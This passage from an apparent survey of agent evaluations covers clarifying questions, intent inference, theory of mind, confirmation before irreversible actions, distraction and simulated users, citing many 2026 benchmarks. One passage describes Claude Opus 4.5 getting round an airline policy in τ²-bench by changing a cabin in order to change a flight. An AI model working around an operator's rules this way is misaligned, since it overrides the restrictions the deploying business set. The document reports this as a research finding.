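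*Beyond Correctness* (2026) found a similar trade-off on database queries. When agents chose how many questions to ask, they tended to stop while some ambiguities remained. Forcing them to ask a set number recovered much of the lost performance. When the number was two, most questions targeted a real ambiguity, but higher numbers led to more questions that didn't matter or that the user couldn't answer.

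How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of its judgement. *CLEAT* (2026) compared several methods on a mix of vague and clear instructions and found that some that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how often they made the right decision.

Current models still waste many of their questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits, some of whom leave requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other models got above 5%. Across all the models and tasks, the agents asked 609 questions:

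- 53% were about something the user had already said
- 24% were about a requirement the user had left out
- 23% had nothing to do with any requirement

The first group looks more like a lapse of attention or memory than good judgement about uncertainty. However, *PersonaCUABench* counts all questions alike, and some in this group may have been reasonable requests to confirm an important detail.

Agents often failed even when they asked the right question. When they asked about an omitted requirement on an information task, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% when the original request spelled out the same requirements. The simulated user may not have given a full answer, or the agent may not have used it. Agents also tended to ask on harder tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

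The decision to ask therefore depends on a, the chance that a question will fix a wrong guess. Asking is worthwhile when a(1 − p)L > c. If L is 60 minutes and c is 5 minutes, as before, and a is 30%, the agent should ask only when it is less than about 72% sure, instead of 92%.

Clarifying questions may also make users less likely to notice errors in the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people read answers from a language model, some containing deliberate errors, with or without clarifying questions beforehand. After clarifying questions, people agreed with 66% of the faulty passages, compared with 57% without them, and reported 30% of the errors instead of 38%. Perhaps an assistant that asks careful questions seems more trustworthy, so people check its answer less.

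The evidence for that is suggestive at best. Each percentage comes from 180 responses, and by a rough calculation the nine-point difference in agreement has a margin of error of about ten points. People asked for changes on 40% of trials after clarifying questions and 54% without, which is a larger difference. A developer who saw only those figures might well conclude that the questions had improved the answers, although the errors remained.

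### How often agents ask in real use

Benchmarks need someone to decide in advance what information is missing from a task. Records of real use don't, but they also don't show when the agent should have asked for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

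Anthropic interprets this as a sign of some calibration, but cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions. Product features could also explain part of the pattern. For example, Claude Code has a mode for agreeing on a plan before the work starts, and people may use it more for complex tasks.

The reasons for stopping are more informative. In the table, Claude sorted the cases into groups, which don't cover every stop or interruption.

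| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was too slow, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
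| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude probably should have asked a question in many of the 32% of interruptions where the user supplied context or corrections. Others corrected plain mistakes that no question would have prevented. Someone would have to read the sessions to tell them apart, and Anthropic's privacy rules don't allow that.

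A low interruption rate doesn't prove that an agent asks for help well, either. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching and stepping in. They may interrupt more because they pay closer attention or set harder tasks, so we can't infer much from the higher rate about whether Claude's questions got worse.

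### Before an action that can't be undone

An agent may need to check before it acts even when it understands a request perfectly. If deleting the wrong folder would destroy a week's work (2,400 minutes) and asking takes 5 minutes, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.8% sure, and few agents' judgement is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

Tests of whether an agent knows when to ask for help are limited. Mazaheri and Mazaheri call irreversible actions the hardest gap in published evaluations, and weighted their own test towards them. The test gives a model 684 short descriptions of situations and asks it to choose the right one of six control decisions for each. In one version, the prompt lists all six decisions, including "confirm". Choosing "confirm" from that list shows that a model recognises a risky action, but not that it would pause before running a delete command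 in the middle of a long job.

*PersonaCUABench* comes closer to testing behaviour. When the user had asked to review the work first, agents asked a question in 78% of the action tasks, mostly to confirm. They asked in 16% when the user had told them to act. The agents clearly responded to the instruction, but they asked nothing in about a fifth of the tasks where the user wanted to review the work.

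OpenAI's figures come from computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-6 Astra caused a harmful or unwanted outcome in 2.4% of them, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. To compare the models fairly, OpenAI ran this test without the confirmation policy that normally applies in its products. The result is good evidence that Astra causes less damage when nothing forces it to check with the user, but it doesn't show whether Astra asks for confirmation at the right moments. OpenAI writes that the model waits for the user's input on consequential decisions, but gives no score for this.

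Asking people to confirm every action is safe only if they keep reading the requests. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and the growing use of automatic approval suggests that many people tire of this. Confirming only irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, would be far less of a burden. Anthropic estimated that these made up 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Claude classified each action from a single tool call, and about half of the calls were for software engineering, where changes are usually easy to undo. An agent that handles payments or correspondence would have to ask more often.

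## Can an agent work out what a user meant?

When a manager tells an agent to "clear out the old invoices", the words alone don't specify what should happen to the invoices. The agent has to work out the manager's probable goal from the words, the situation and normal business practice. This is called intent inference, and Bayes' rule gives it an exact form.

Suppose that, before considering the wording, the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the manager wanting the invoices archived, 0.2 to her wanting them deleted and 0.1 to her wanting something else, such as getting them paid. These priors come from context and norms, such as most firms' practice of keeping old invoices for tax purposes. The agent then estimates how often people with each aim would use the manager's words.

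| What the manager wants | Prior | Chance of these words | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 31% |
| Archive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Something else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3% |

Each posterior is the product divided by the total, 0.32. The wording favours deletion, but the priors outweigh it. In a firm that deletes invoices after seven years, the priors for eight-year-old invoices might be 0.8 for deletion and 0.1 for each of the others. The chance that she wants them deleted would then rise to 91%.

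Even then, the agent probably shouldn't delete anything. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to correct a mistaken archive and 600 minutes to reconstruct invoices that someone needed. With the original priors, archiving wastes 1.7 minutes on average and deleting wastes about 410. With the second firm's priors, the figures are 4.7 and 55 minutes. Deleting is better only if the agent is more than 99% sure that the manager wanted the invoices deleted. If asking also takes 5 minutes, the agent's best option is to archive the invoices and tell the manager what it did.

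### What someone else believes

The classic tests of theory of mind use short stories. Usually, a character watches someone put an object in a box and then leaves the room. While she is away, someone else moves the object. The child or model has to say where she will look when she returns. The right answer is the box, because she doesn't know about the move. The story isolates the ability to keep another person's belief separate from the facts. An agent needs this ability when, for example, a user asks for a meeting with a colleague who left the company last week.

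Language models have done well on such stories for some time. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) cites one study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of the false-belief tasks and another in which it performed at or above human level on a wider set. But Ullman found that small, irrelevant changes to the stories lowered scores significantly, and Shapira and colleagues found that performance was brittle under adversarial conditions. The models' training data includes many stories of this kind, and probably the tests themselves, so the models may be completing a familiar pattern without tracking anyone's beliefs.

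A model can also identify a belief and then fail to use it. SimpleToM, another set of stories, has questions about a character's mental state, what the character will do next, and whether that behaviour is reasonable. A story might describe a shopper picking up a sealed carton of sour milk. The questions would then be whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it, and whether paying would be reasonable.

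*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, correctly answered 99.4% of questions about mental states, but only 28.9% about behaviour and 26.2% about judgement. Each question had two possible answers, so the model did much worse than guessing on behaviour and judgement. It must have been making a consistent mistake, perhaps assuming that a character knew whatever the reader knew.

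Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score on behaviour to 63.2%, so part of the problem was applying what it knew. Worked examples raised that score to 66.0% but lowered the score on judgement to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues recommend that researchers report recognition and application separately, which seems sensible because neither result is visible in the overall average of 51.5%. However, they tested only three fairly small models, and on another benchmark, OpenToM, the gap was never above 8.5 points.

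### Acting on a belief

Ackerman's own test relies less on familiar patterns because the model has to act. The model plays a text game with a teammate and opponents who come and go while objects move between containers. One player will have to name what is in a container, and a right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, the model can pass without a penalty, or it can tell another player something or ask for information by giving up half a point.

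Suppose the teammate saw a ball go into the box and left before someone swapped it for a banana. If the teammate has to answer, the model should give up the half-point to tell them. If the teammate saw the swap, the model should pass. If an opponent has to answer, the model should keep quiet or lie.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Without written reasoning, none older than GPT-5 beat chance. The most recent ones matched the ten human players at modelling other people, and with reasoning the best models got nearly everything right. When models answered directly, they scored lower if there were extra changes in what the players believed, but extra irrelevant events had little consistent effect. This suggests that the models were tracking beliefs.

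A player who leaves the room while others stay may have outdated information and should ask. Without written reasoning, every model stayed close to chance at noticing when it lacked information. Coding agents face a similar problem when a colleague may have edited a file since the agent last read it, although they can usually reason before acting.

The contrast suggests that story tests are a poor guide to progress. GPT-4 was already doing very well on them by 2024, so scores had little room to rise as models got better at acting. Later models still failed the game unless they could reason first. Ackerman's game is also artificial, and good play in it doesn't guarantee that a model can work out what a vague email means.

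Winning a game can also be a misleading measure of social skill. Mirakhor (2026) ran more than 8,700 games of AmongUs-X with models from 21 families. In the game, impostors hide among a crew that tries to find them. Ratings based on wins tracked how well the crew detected impostors, but did not reflect the impostors' skill at deception at all. Mirakhor therefore had the models state their beliefs at fixed points during the game, which gave a more direct measure.

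### Working through a customer

In technical support, the user often has to carry out the steps, so the agent has to explain them and find out what happened. In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues isolated some of this work by running the telecom tasks in two ways. In one, the agent helped a simulated customer who operated a phone. In the other, the agent controlled the phone itself and worked from a written summary of the problem. Having to go through the customer lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25.

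Theory of mind doesn't account for all of that drop, because the summary also gave the agent the success criteria and a conversation adds steps that can go wrong. Barres and colleagues also varied the customer's personality. One customer was a patient office administrator comfortable with her phone, and another was a retired librarian flustered by technical terms. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. But customers given no personality were about as hard to help as the librarian, or harder, so expertise can't be the whole explanation.

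Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap between experts and novices, although this is where an agent most needs to adapt its explanations. The results also come from early-2025 models. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since reported that the best text agents score about 85% on τ-bench tasks, so agents may well lose less performance now when they have to work through a customer.

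### What users leave unsaid

Some requests come with conditions that nobody would think to mention. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios built around such conditions, set on a simulated iPhone. In one, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. Connecting the AirPods satisfies the literal request, but each listener will hear only one stereo channel unless the agent turns on mono audio, and one side will be too quiet unless it also fixes the balance. Turning on mono audio pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to restart it.

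A request to delete old documents to free up space is closer to the invoice example. The agent should keep active projects and files without a backup, even though deleting the largest old files would free the most space.

GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, meeting every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. This score doesn't measure how often agents understand people in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised scenarios until a model failed and discarded any that every leading model passed. In many partly successful runs, agents didn't look for context they could have found, such as a clash in the calendar, so they lacked the evidence they needed to judge what the user wanted.

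An ordinary agent may already infer much of what a user meant. *AURA* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, on 100 questions that hid the user's real need. Coverage of that need, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.22 for an agent that took the questions literally, 0.73 for an ordinary agent and 0.80 for one with an extra step for inferring intent. The extra step made no clear difference in a test without worked examples in the prompt.

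Other unstated details depend on the person. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a log of 3,051 events from the phone of an invented user, Jordan Avery, and 130 vague requests. "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out the restaurant, the time and the number of people. The agent can infer the restaurant from past bookings, but it has to ask about the other two because only Jordan knows them.

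| Model | Required actions done | Inferable details right | Details only Jordan knows right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 36.2% |

Agents were much better at carrying out a request than at tailoring it to Jordan. Sometimes they didn't notice that they had a choice to make. One agent, for example, booked a round trip for whatever dates the app had already filled in.

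The 50 most relevant events from the history raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on inferable details from 35% to 63%, and the full log did not raise it further. But with more history, Qwen asked for fewer of the details that only Jordan knew. It may have inferred too much from past behaviour, a tendency Ning and colleagues also noticed in its reasoning.

People's preferences also change. For example, Jordan has mostly booked window seats but has chosen the aisle in recent months, so an agent should now book the aisle. In other tasks, Jordan asks for something unusual, such as a premium taxi for a special trip. Agents made worse choices in both kinds of task than overall, though their success at carrying out actions didn't fall in the same way. Only 21 of the benchmark's 130 tasks are of these two kinds, and all 130 concern the same invented person, so the benchmark can't show how well agents adapt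 to different people.

*π-Bench* (2026) follows users through longer workflows and marks each hidden requirement as completed, inferred or provided. This helps separate an agent that worked out what the user wanted from one the user had to tell.

### Earning someone's trust

An agent may also have to deal with people who have no reason to help it. CrucibleBench, an early-stage independent project, places a model in a text-based game world with 12 rooms and four characters. Each character has levels of trust and suspicion that change with the model's actions. In one run, GPT-5.4 needed a captain to recommend it for the town watch. It gave him a signet ring it had found in the barracks, then asked for the recommendation and got it on turn 14 of 50.

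CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents* reports results for 13 models, with 50 runs each. GPT-5.4 reached its goal in 68% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 48% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 30%. The most common problem was "dialogue looping" (addressing the same character at least eight times in a run), which occurred in 14% to 66% of runs by leading models. The project's developers see this as repeating a failed approach, but some of it could be reasonable persistence.

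The project's overall ranking is much less reliable than its success rates. Part of the score depends on a language model that classifies dialogue, and this classifier's agreement with another judge ranged from 21.7% to 84.8%, depending on which model was playing. When the parts that relied on the classifier were removed, GPT-5.4 fell from first to fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fourth to first, although Sonnet had reached its goal in only 24% of runs. Each model also had only two kinds of goal. The developers call the project a proof of concept and don't claim it is a validated measure of social intelligence.

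Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* uses more ordinary situations, in which an agent schedules meetings or negotiates purchases for a user. It scores how good the result is for the user separately from how carefully the agent reached it, so an agent that negotiates carelessly but gets a good deal by luck still scores poorly for care.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Many of these tests use a language model to play the user, and that model can make mistakes. Barres and colleagues checked conversations by hand and found that the simulated customer made errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom. In 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively, the errors made the task impossible for any agent. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom error rate to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and see.

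A simulated user that follows its script perfectly may still be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in the 165 τ-bench tasks. The table shows some of the differences between people and GPT-4o as customers.

| Share of the customer's messages that were | People | GPT-4o |
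|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and other details at the start, whereas a person might say only that they need help with a return. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A benchmark that uses such a simulator probably overstates how well an agent can find out what a customer wants.

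Changing the simulator can also change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues also asked people in four countries to complete 18 of the tasks. The tasks were spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, so the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. On tasks that the agent completed in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Some of that apparent improvement may be due to chance, because an agent can fail five times in a row on a task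 it would sometimes complete.

The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Testing with a single simulated customer can't reveal such differences.

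Simulators are still useful because they are cheap and repeatable. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. Their human participants were also playing roles, so even this check is less realistic than observing customers with real problems.

Developers can also try to make simulated users more realistic, but this is hard. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Sierra has had more success making its simulated users demanding. Callers in its voice tests interrupt, lose patience and phone from noisy places. The voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks in these conditions, compared with 31% to 51%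 in ideal ones. Mishearing accounts for many of the failures, so the drop doesn't measure social cognition alone.

### When several readings are reasonable

A test of intent needs an answer key, and reasonable people may disagree with it. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded. They said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Some participants may have missed a mistake in the database, but others may have been happy with an outcome that the benchmark didn't allow.

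Claude Opus 4.5 found one such outcome in τ²-bench. A customer wanted to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The policy did allow a change of cabin, and passengers in other cabins could change their flights, so Claude's solution was to change the cabin first and then the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure because its reference answer was a refusal.

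Anthropic's system card classifies the case as "policy loophole discovery". The company's launch post, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes it as an unanticipated way of helping the customer. Both descriptions are fair, since the customer wanted a different flight and the airline presumably wanted to prevent the change. The right answer depends on whose intention counts. Claude stopped using the loophole when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent changes by any route.

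Many disputed answers are errors in the benchmark. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 original airline tasks and leaves out those with wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or other faults. This makes the scores more trustworthy but also removes some cases in which an agent would have to choose between interpretations of an instruction.

Another solution is to accept more than one answer. When the right move was unclear, such as when an opponent might or might not believe a lie, Ackerman counted every defensible move as correct. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter instead required every reviewer to agree that users would share each unstated expectation. This should exclude eccentric requirements, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that expectations may differ with culture, age and technical background.

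For the invoice request, a fair answer key could accept either archiving the invoices or asking the manager what to do with them, but reject deleting them without confirmation, because she probably wanted to keep them. Two agents could then interpret her request differently and both pass.

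## Does an agent notice what matters and ignore what does not?

Suppose an agent is archiving a firm's old invoices when someone emails that the auditors need the 2019 ones left where they are. Forty newsletters arrive in the same hour. Even if the agent understood the manager's request perfectly, it now has to notice the one email that matters among 41 and change what it is doing.

That takes attention. The word also names a part of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Before it produces each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer gives every earlier token i a relevance score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

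wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

An attention layer in a language model mixes information from earlier tokens in proportion to the weights it gives them. In the standard version every weight is above zero, so in this sense the model attends to everything in its context, including newsletters. Attention in the psychologists' sense shows in behaviour, as when an email from auditors changes the agent's next steps and the newsletters don't. An evaluator can check that from the trajectory without looking at any weights.

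### Lapses of attention in a run

Burnell and colleagues distinguish several kinds of attention, and each can fail in its own way while the agent archives the invoices.

| Kind of attention | What the agent has to do | What a failure might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | Work from the relevant records and ignore the rest | Takes its list of invoices from an outdated copy in another folder |
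| Sustained | Keep up its focus until the end | Checks the dates on the first 50 invoices and archives the rest unread |
| Shifting | Move its focus when the task requires it | Goes on tidying file names and never turns to the final check |
| Stimulus-driven | Respond to a change it wasn't looking for | Receives the auditors' email and moves the 2019 invoices anyway |

The trajectory doesn't always show which faculty failed. If the harness had deleted the auditors' email from the context to save space, the agent would have failed at memory. When agents left files unopened in Smyth and colleagues' reviews, the cause could have been poor sustained attention or a tendency to stop early.

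### How to test for distraction

The simplest way to test selective attention is to run the same task twice, once in a clean workspace and once with irrelevant but plausible-looking files added. Suppose an agent passes 80% of the clean runs and 65% of the cluttered ones. Some of that 15-point drop may come from the extra searching that any large workspace requires, rather than from being misled. Running the task a third time with the same number of obviously unrelated files, such as holiday photographs, can separate the two effects. If the agent passes 77% of those runs, the number of files accounts for about 3 points of the drop and their misleading content for the other 12.

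To test how an agent responds to a change, the evaluator alters information after the agent has read it. For example, the auditors' email could arrive after the agent has listed the invoices but before it moves any. In other runs, a newsletter should arrive at the same point, to distinguish an agent that recognizes the important email from one that stops and rechecks everything after any email.

Measuring sustained attention requires a longer test with rare events. An agent might watch an inbox for eight hours in which one message in a hundred matters, and the evaluator would compare its performance in the first hour with its performance in the last. With only ten relevant messages, a measured hit rate of 80% has a standard error of about 13 points, so detecting a decline takes many runs, which makes such tests expensive.

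In all of these tests, the share of relevant changes that an agent catches can mislead if nobody counts its false alarms. As in the example of sorting faulty code from sound, d′ combines the two by subtracting z(false-alarm rate) from z(hit rate):

| | Relevant changes it reacts to | Irrelevant changes it reacts to | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 20% | 0.84 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.7 |
| Agent B | 96% | 90% | 1.75 − 1.28 ≈ 0.5 |

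Agent B catches more of the relevant changes, but only because it reacts to nearly everything. It is much worse at telling relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

When relevant events are rare, even agent A reacts mostly to irrelevant ones. If 10 out of 1,000 messages matter, it reacts to 8 of those and to 198 of the others, so only about 4% of its reactions are justified. To raise that share to half at the same hit rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%, which means a d′ of about 3.2.

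A higher d′ doesn't always make an agent more useful, because d′ doesn't reflect how serious each kind of error is. If missing the auditors' email would be a disaster and a needless check takes two seconds, the firm might reasonably prefer agent B.

### ShellBench and its cluttered workspaces

Most agent benchmarks contain little for an agent to ignore. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 benchmarks and found that only five, including ShellBench itself, start every task in a realistic workspace with files the task doesn't need. The well-known benchmarks WebArena (web tasks) and OSWorld (desktop tasks) are not among the five.

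The OpenClaw Foundation, a nonprofit connected with one of the harnesses tested, launched ShellBench with several partners in November 2026. They grouped about 10.5 million requests to personal assistants by topic and based 100 tasks on the common patterns. A typical request is 43 words, and a typical workspace has 188 files, such as emails, receipts, calendars and saved web pages. Many of the files are out of date or contradict each other.

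A language model grades 90 of the tasks against 721 yes-or-no criteria, 381 of which concern safety. Code tests grade the other 10. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion.

Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, reported 53,100 runs by 12 models in five harnesses. GPT-6 Astra had the best average, at 62.5%. Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, reported that 15.7% of runs failed at least one safety criterion. About 10% of the runs that met every correctness criterion still failed on safety.

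The December version of the results covers 19 models and 84,600 runs. The best average is still 62.5%, but the share of runs with a safety failure has risen to 17.1%. The seven added models probably explain the rise, since four of them have safety failure rates above 23%.

An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, so a low score doesn't mean that it got most things wrong. As with the blockers in HiL-Bench, small chances of failure add up. An agent with an independent 94% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about 63% of tasks with the median number of criteria, 7.5.

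When an agent fails a task, distraction may be only a small part of the reason. In one task, a user wants a restaurant for dinner with three friends, and the workspace has 180 files. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private event. Another restaurant has a free table, but at the wrong branch. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs (98%), so they almost always rejected the misleading records.

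Yet only 220 of those runs passed. Another 518 failed only because the agent didn't name all the files behind its decision about budget and timing. Zainab had asked for these files, so an agent may have lost track of part of her request. But the grading rules require five particular records, and an agent could reasonably think that fewer were decisive.

The most frequent safety failures are also a mixture. The table shows some of them, each from 846 runs.

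| What the agent had to do | Runs that failed | Is attention a likely cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan around a child's school pickup, or turn down a work call | 76.4% | Possibly, but the agent may have seen the clash and not thought it needed mentioning |
| Avoid recommending duplicate or incorrect freight payments | 40.2% | Partly, since the task also involves reconciling figures |
| Reject a train page saved for an earlier trip, and put a pickup before a nonrefundable seat | 39.1% | Yes for the old page, less so for the choice of priorities |
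| Flag a screenshot that shows a bank token, and keep it from colleagues | 24.2% | Unclear, since the agent may have noticed the token but not treated it as secret |
| Treat an old train journey as superseded, and ignore other stale records | 9.7% | Yes |
| Name Meera Shah as the contact, and send nothing to Meera Iyer | 8.7% | Probably, though an agent that named nobody also failed |

The cases that look most like failures of selective attention are among the less common ones. The percentages also come from some of the worst results across 17 tasks, so they don't represent the whole benchmark.

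Some of the safety failures may be errors by the judge. When people checked a sample of its safety decisions, they agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. A few runs also failed every criterion, probably because the agent produced nothing to grade.

In a press report at launch, *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, Rubio-Licht (2026) wrote that 51% of failures came from leaving information out, and that the agent had collected the missing information in 87% of those cases. If so, agents often went wrong when writing the answer. But the December paper doesn't repeat these figures, and Koc and colleagues caution that their counts can't show which records an agent read.

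ShellBench therefore measures how well agents finish ordinary jobs in cluttered surroundings, but it can't show how much the clutter lowers their performance. To measure that, someone would have to run the same tasks without the misleading files. The team plans to release 20 of the tasks, so other researchers could try this.

### Information that agents see but don't use

An agent can have something important in its context and do nothing about it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) measures this by putting complete solutions into the environments of three benchmarks. In the coding and command-line tasks, the solution was a file called `solution.sh`. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, it was a command listed in the help text. The paper counts how often the solution appeared in the agent's context and how often the agent then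 opened or ran it.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the solution appeared | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Up to 6% |

The ranges cover three open-weight models. In 97.5% of its AppWorld runs, one of them, gpt-oss-120b, read that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it called the command in only 0.5% of runs.

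This looks like a severe failure of stimulus-driven attention, but some of it could be restraint. Copying an answer found by chance looks a lot like cheating, which developers try to train agents not to do.

Some other results fit inattention better. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned for longer, it used the solution in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs instead of 11%. On the same benchmark, the prompt that worked best with planted solutions also worked best on the original tasks. Giving agents a file-editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had found, perhaps because they went straight to their usual editing routine. A cleaner test would plant information that an honest agent should use, such as a note that a folder has moved.

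*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. Its software analyzes successful runs of a command-line task, finds something the agent took for granted, and changes it before a new run starts. For example, a folder the agent normally writes to may become read-only. The instructions and grading stay the same, and the task is still possible.

On 87 pairs of original and altered tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.5 solved 88.8% of the originals and 79.7% of the altered versions. Kimi-2.6 and GPT-5.4-mini both solved about 75% of the originals, but Kimi-2.6's success rate fell by 12 points on the altered versions and GPT-5.4-mini's by 29, a difference that the original tasks alone would not have shown. The comparison may favor GPT-5.5, because it created the altered tasks and the researchers kept only those it could solve at least once.

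An altered task can also be harder simply because it takes more work. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a third version in which the instructions mention the change but give no advice about it. The share of the loss that this recovers is

(P_disclosed − P_altered) / (P_original − P_altered).

If an agent solves 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the altered ones, and 80% of the altered ones when told about the change, then telling it recovers 20 of the 30 lost percentage points. The other 10 are lost because the change is hard to deal with even when the agent knows about it.

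Singh and colleagues found that telling agents about the change recovered a substantial part of the loss. But the agents had often already seen evidence of the change, such as an error message. The weaker ones repeated what had failed and gave up early, while the stronger ones worked out the cause and changed their plan. Much of what went wrong after agents noticed the error was a failure of reasoning and metacognitive control.

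### Changes while the agent is working

In those tests, the surprise is in place before the agent begins. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes the hidden rules of an environment during the test, and agents struggled to adapt. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary work. It simulates a phone with 12 apps, and the phone's clock keeps running while the agent thinks. Messages arrive, orders change and people cancel rides.

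One group of scenarios tests adaptability. In one, the agent arranges to view a property with the user's friend Kaida, and has to update the arrangement if she replies suggesting a different property or time, which she may or may not do. GPT-5 succeeded in 40.4% of these scenarios, compared with 69.2% of those that only required a long series of actions. Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning turned on, scored 42.1% and 62.1%.

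It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-5 failed to notice the change 60% of the time, for several reasons:

- The user's request mentions that Kaida may reply, so the agent knows what to look for.
- By default, the harness puts a notification of the reply straight into the agent's context.
- The change comes after the agent has finished the first part of the job, and a mistake in that part also counts as a failure.

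A stricter test of attention could use the same software with notifications turned off, so that the agent has to remember to check the inbox. Turning on notifications for everything, including new products in the shopping app, would test whether the agent can ignore the irrelevant ones.

Another group of scenarios requires the agent to act on time, for example by ordering a taxi if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored 0% on these, but 34.4% when the researchers stopped the clock while it generated text. Most of the failures this fixed were due to slowness, so a test of attention shouldn't count them as missed events.

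Froger and colleagues also repeated tasks with different amounts of "noise". Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% with none, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% with a lot. The small rise is probably chance, but the fall at the highest level is too large to dismiss. The noise included failing tools and changed commands as well as irrelevant messages, so an agent could ignore every irrelevant message and still fail because a tool didn't work.

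The entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* date from September 2025, so they show little about the agents people use now.

### Long contexts

During a long task, an agent's own work adds irrelevant material to its context. After several hours, the context may contain old file listings, failed attempts and abandoned plans, along with the one line the agent needs.

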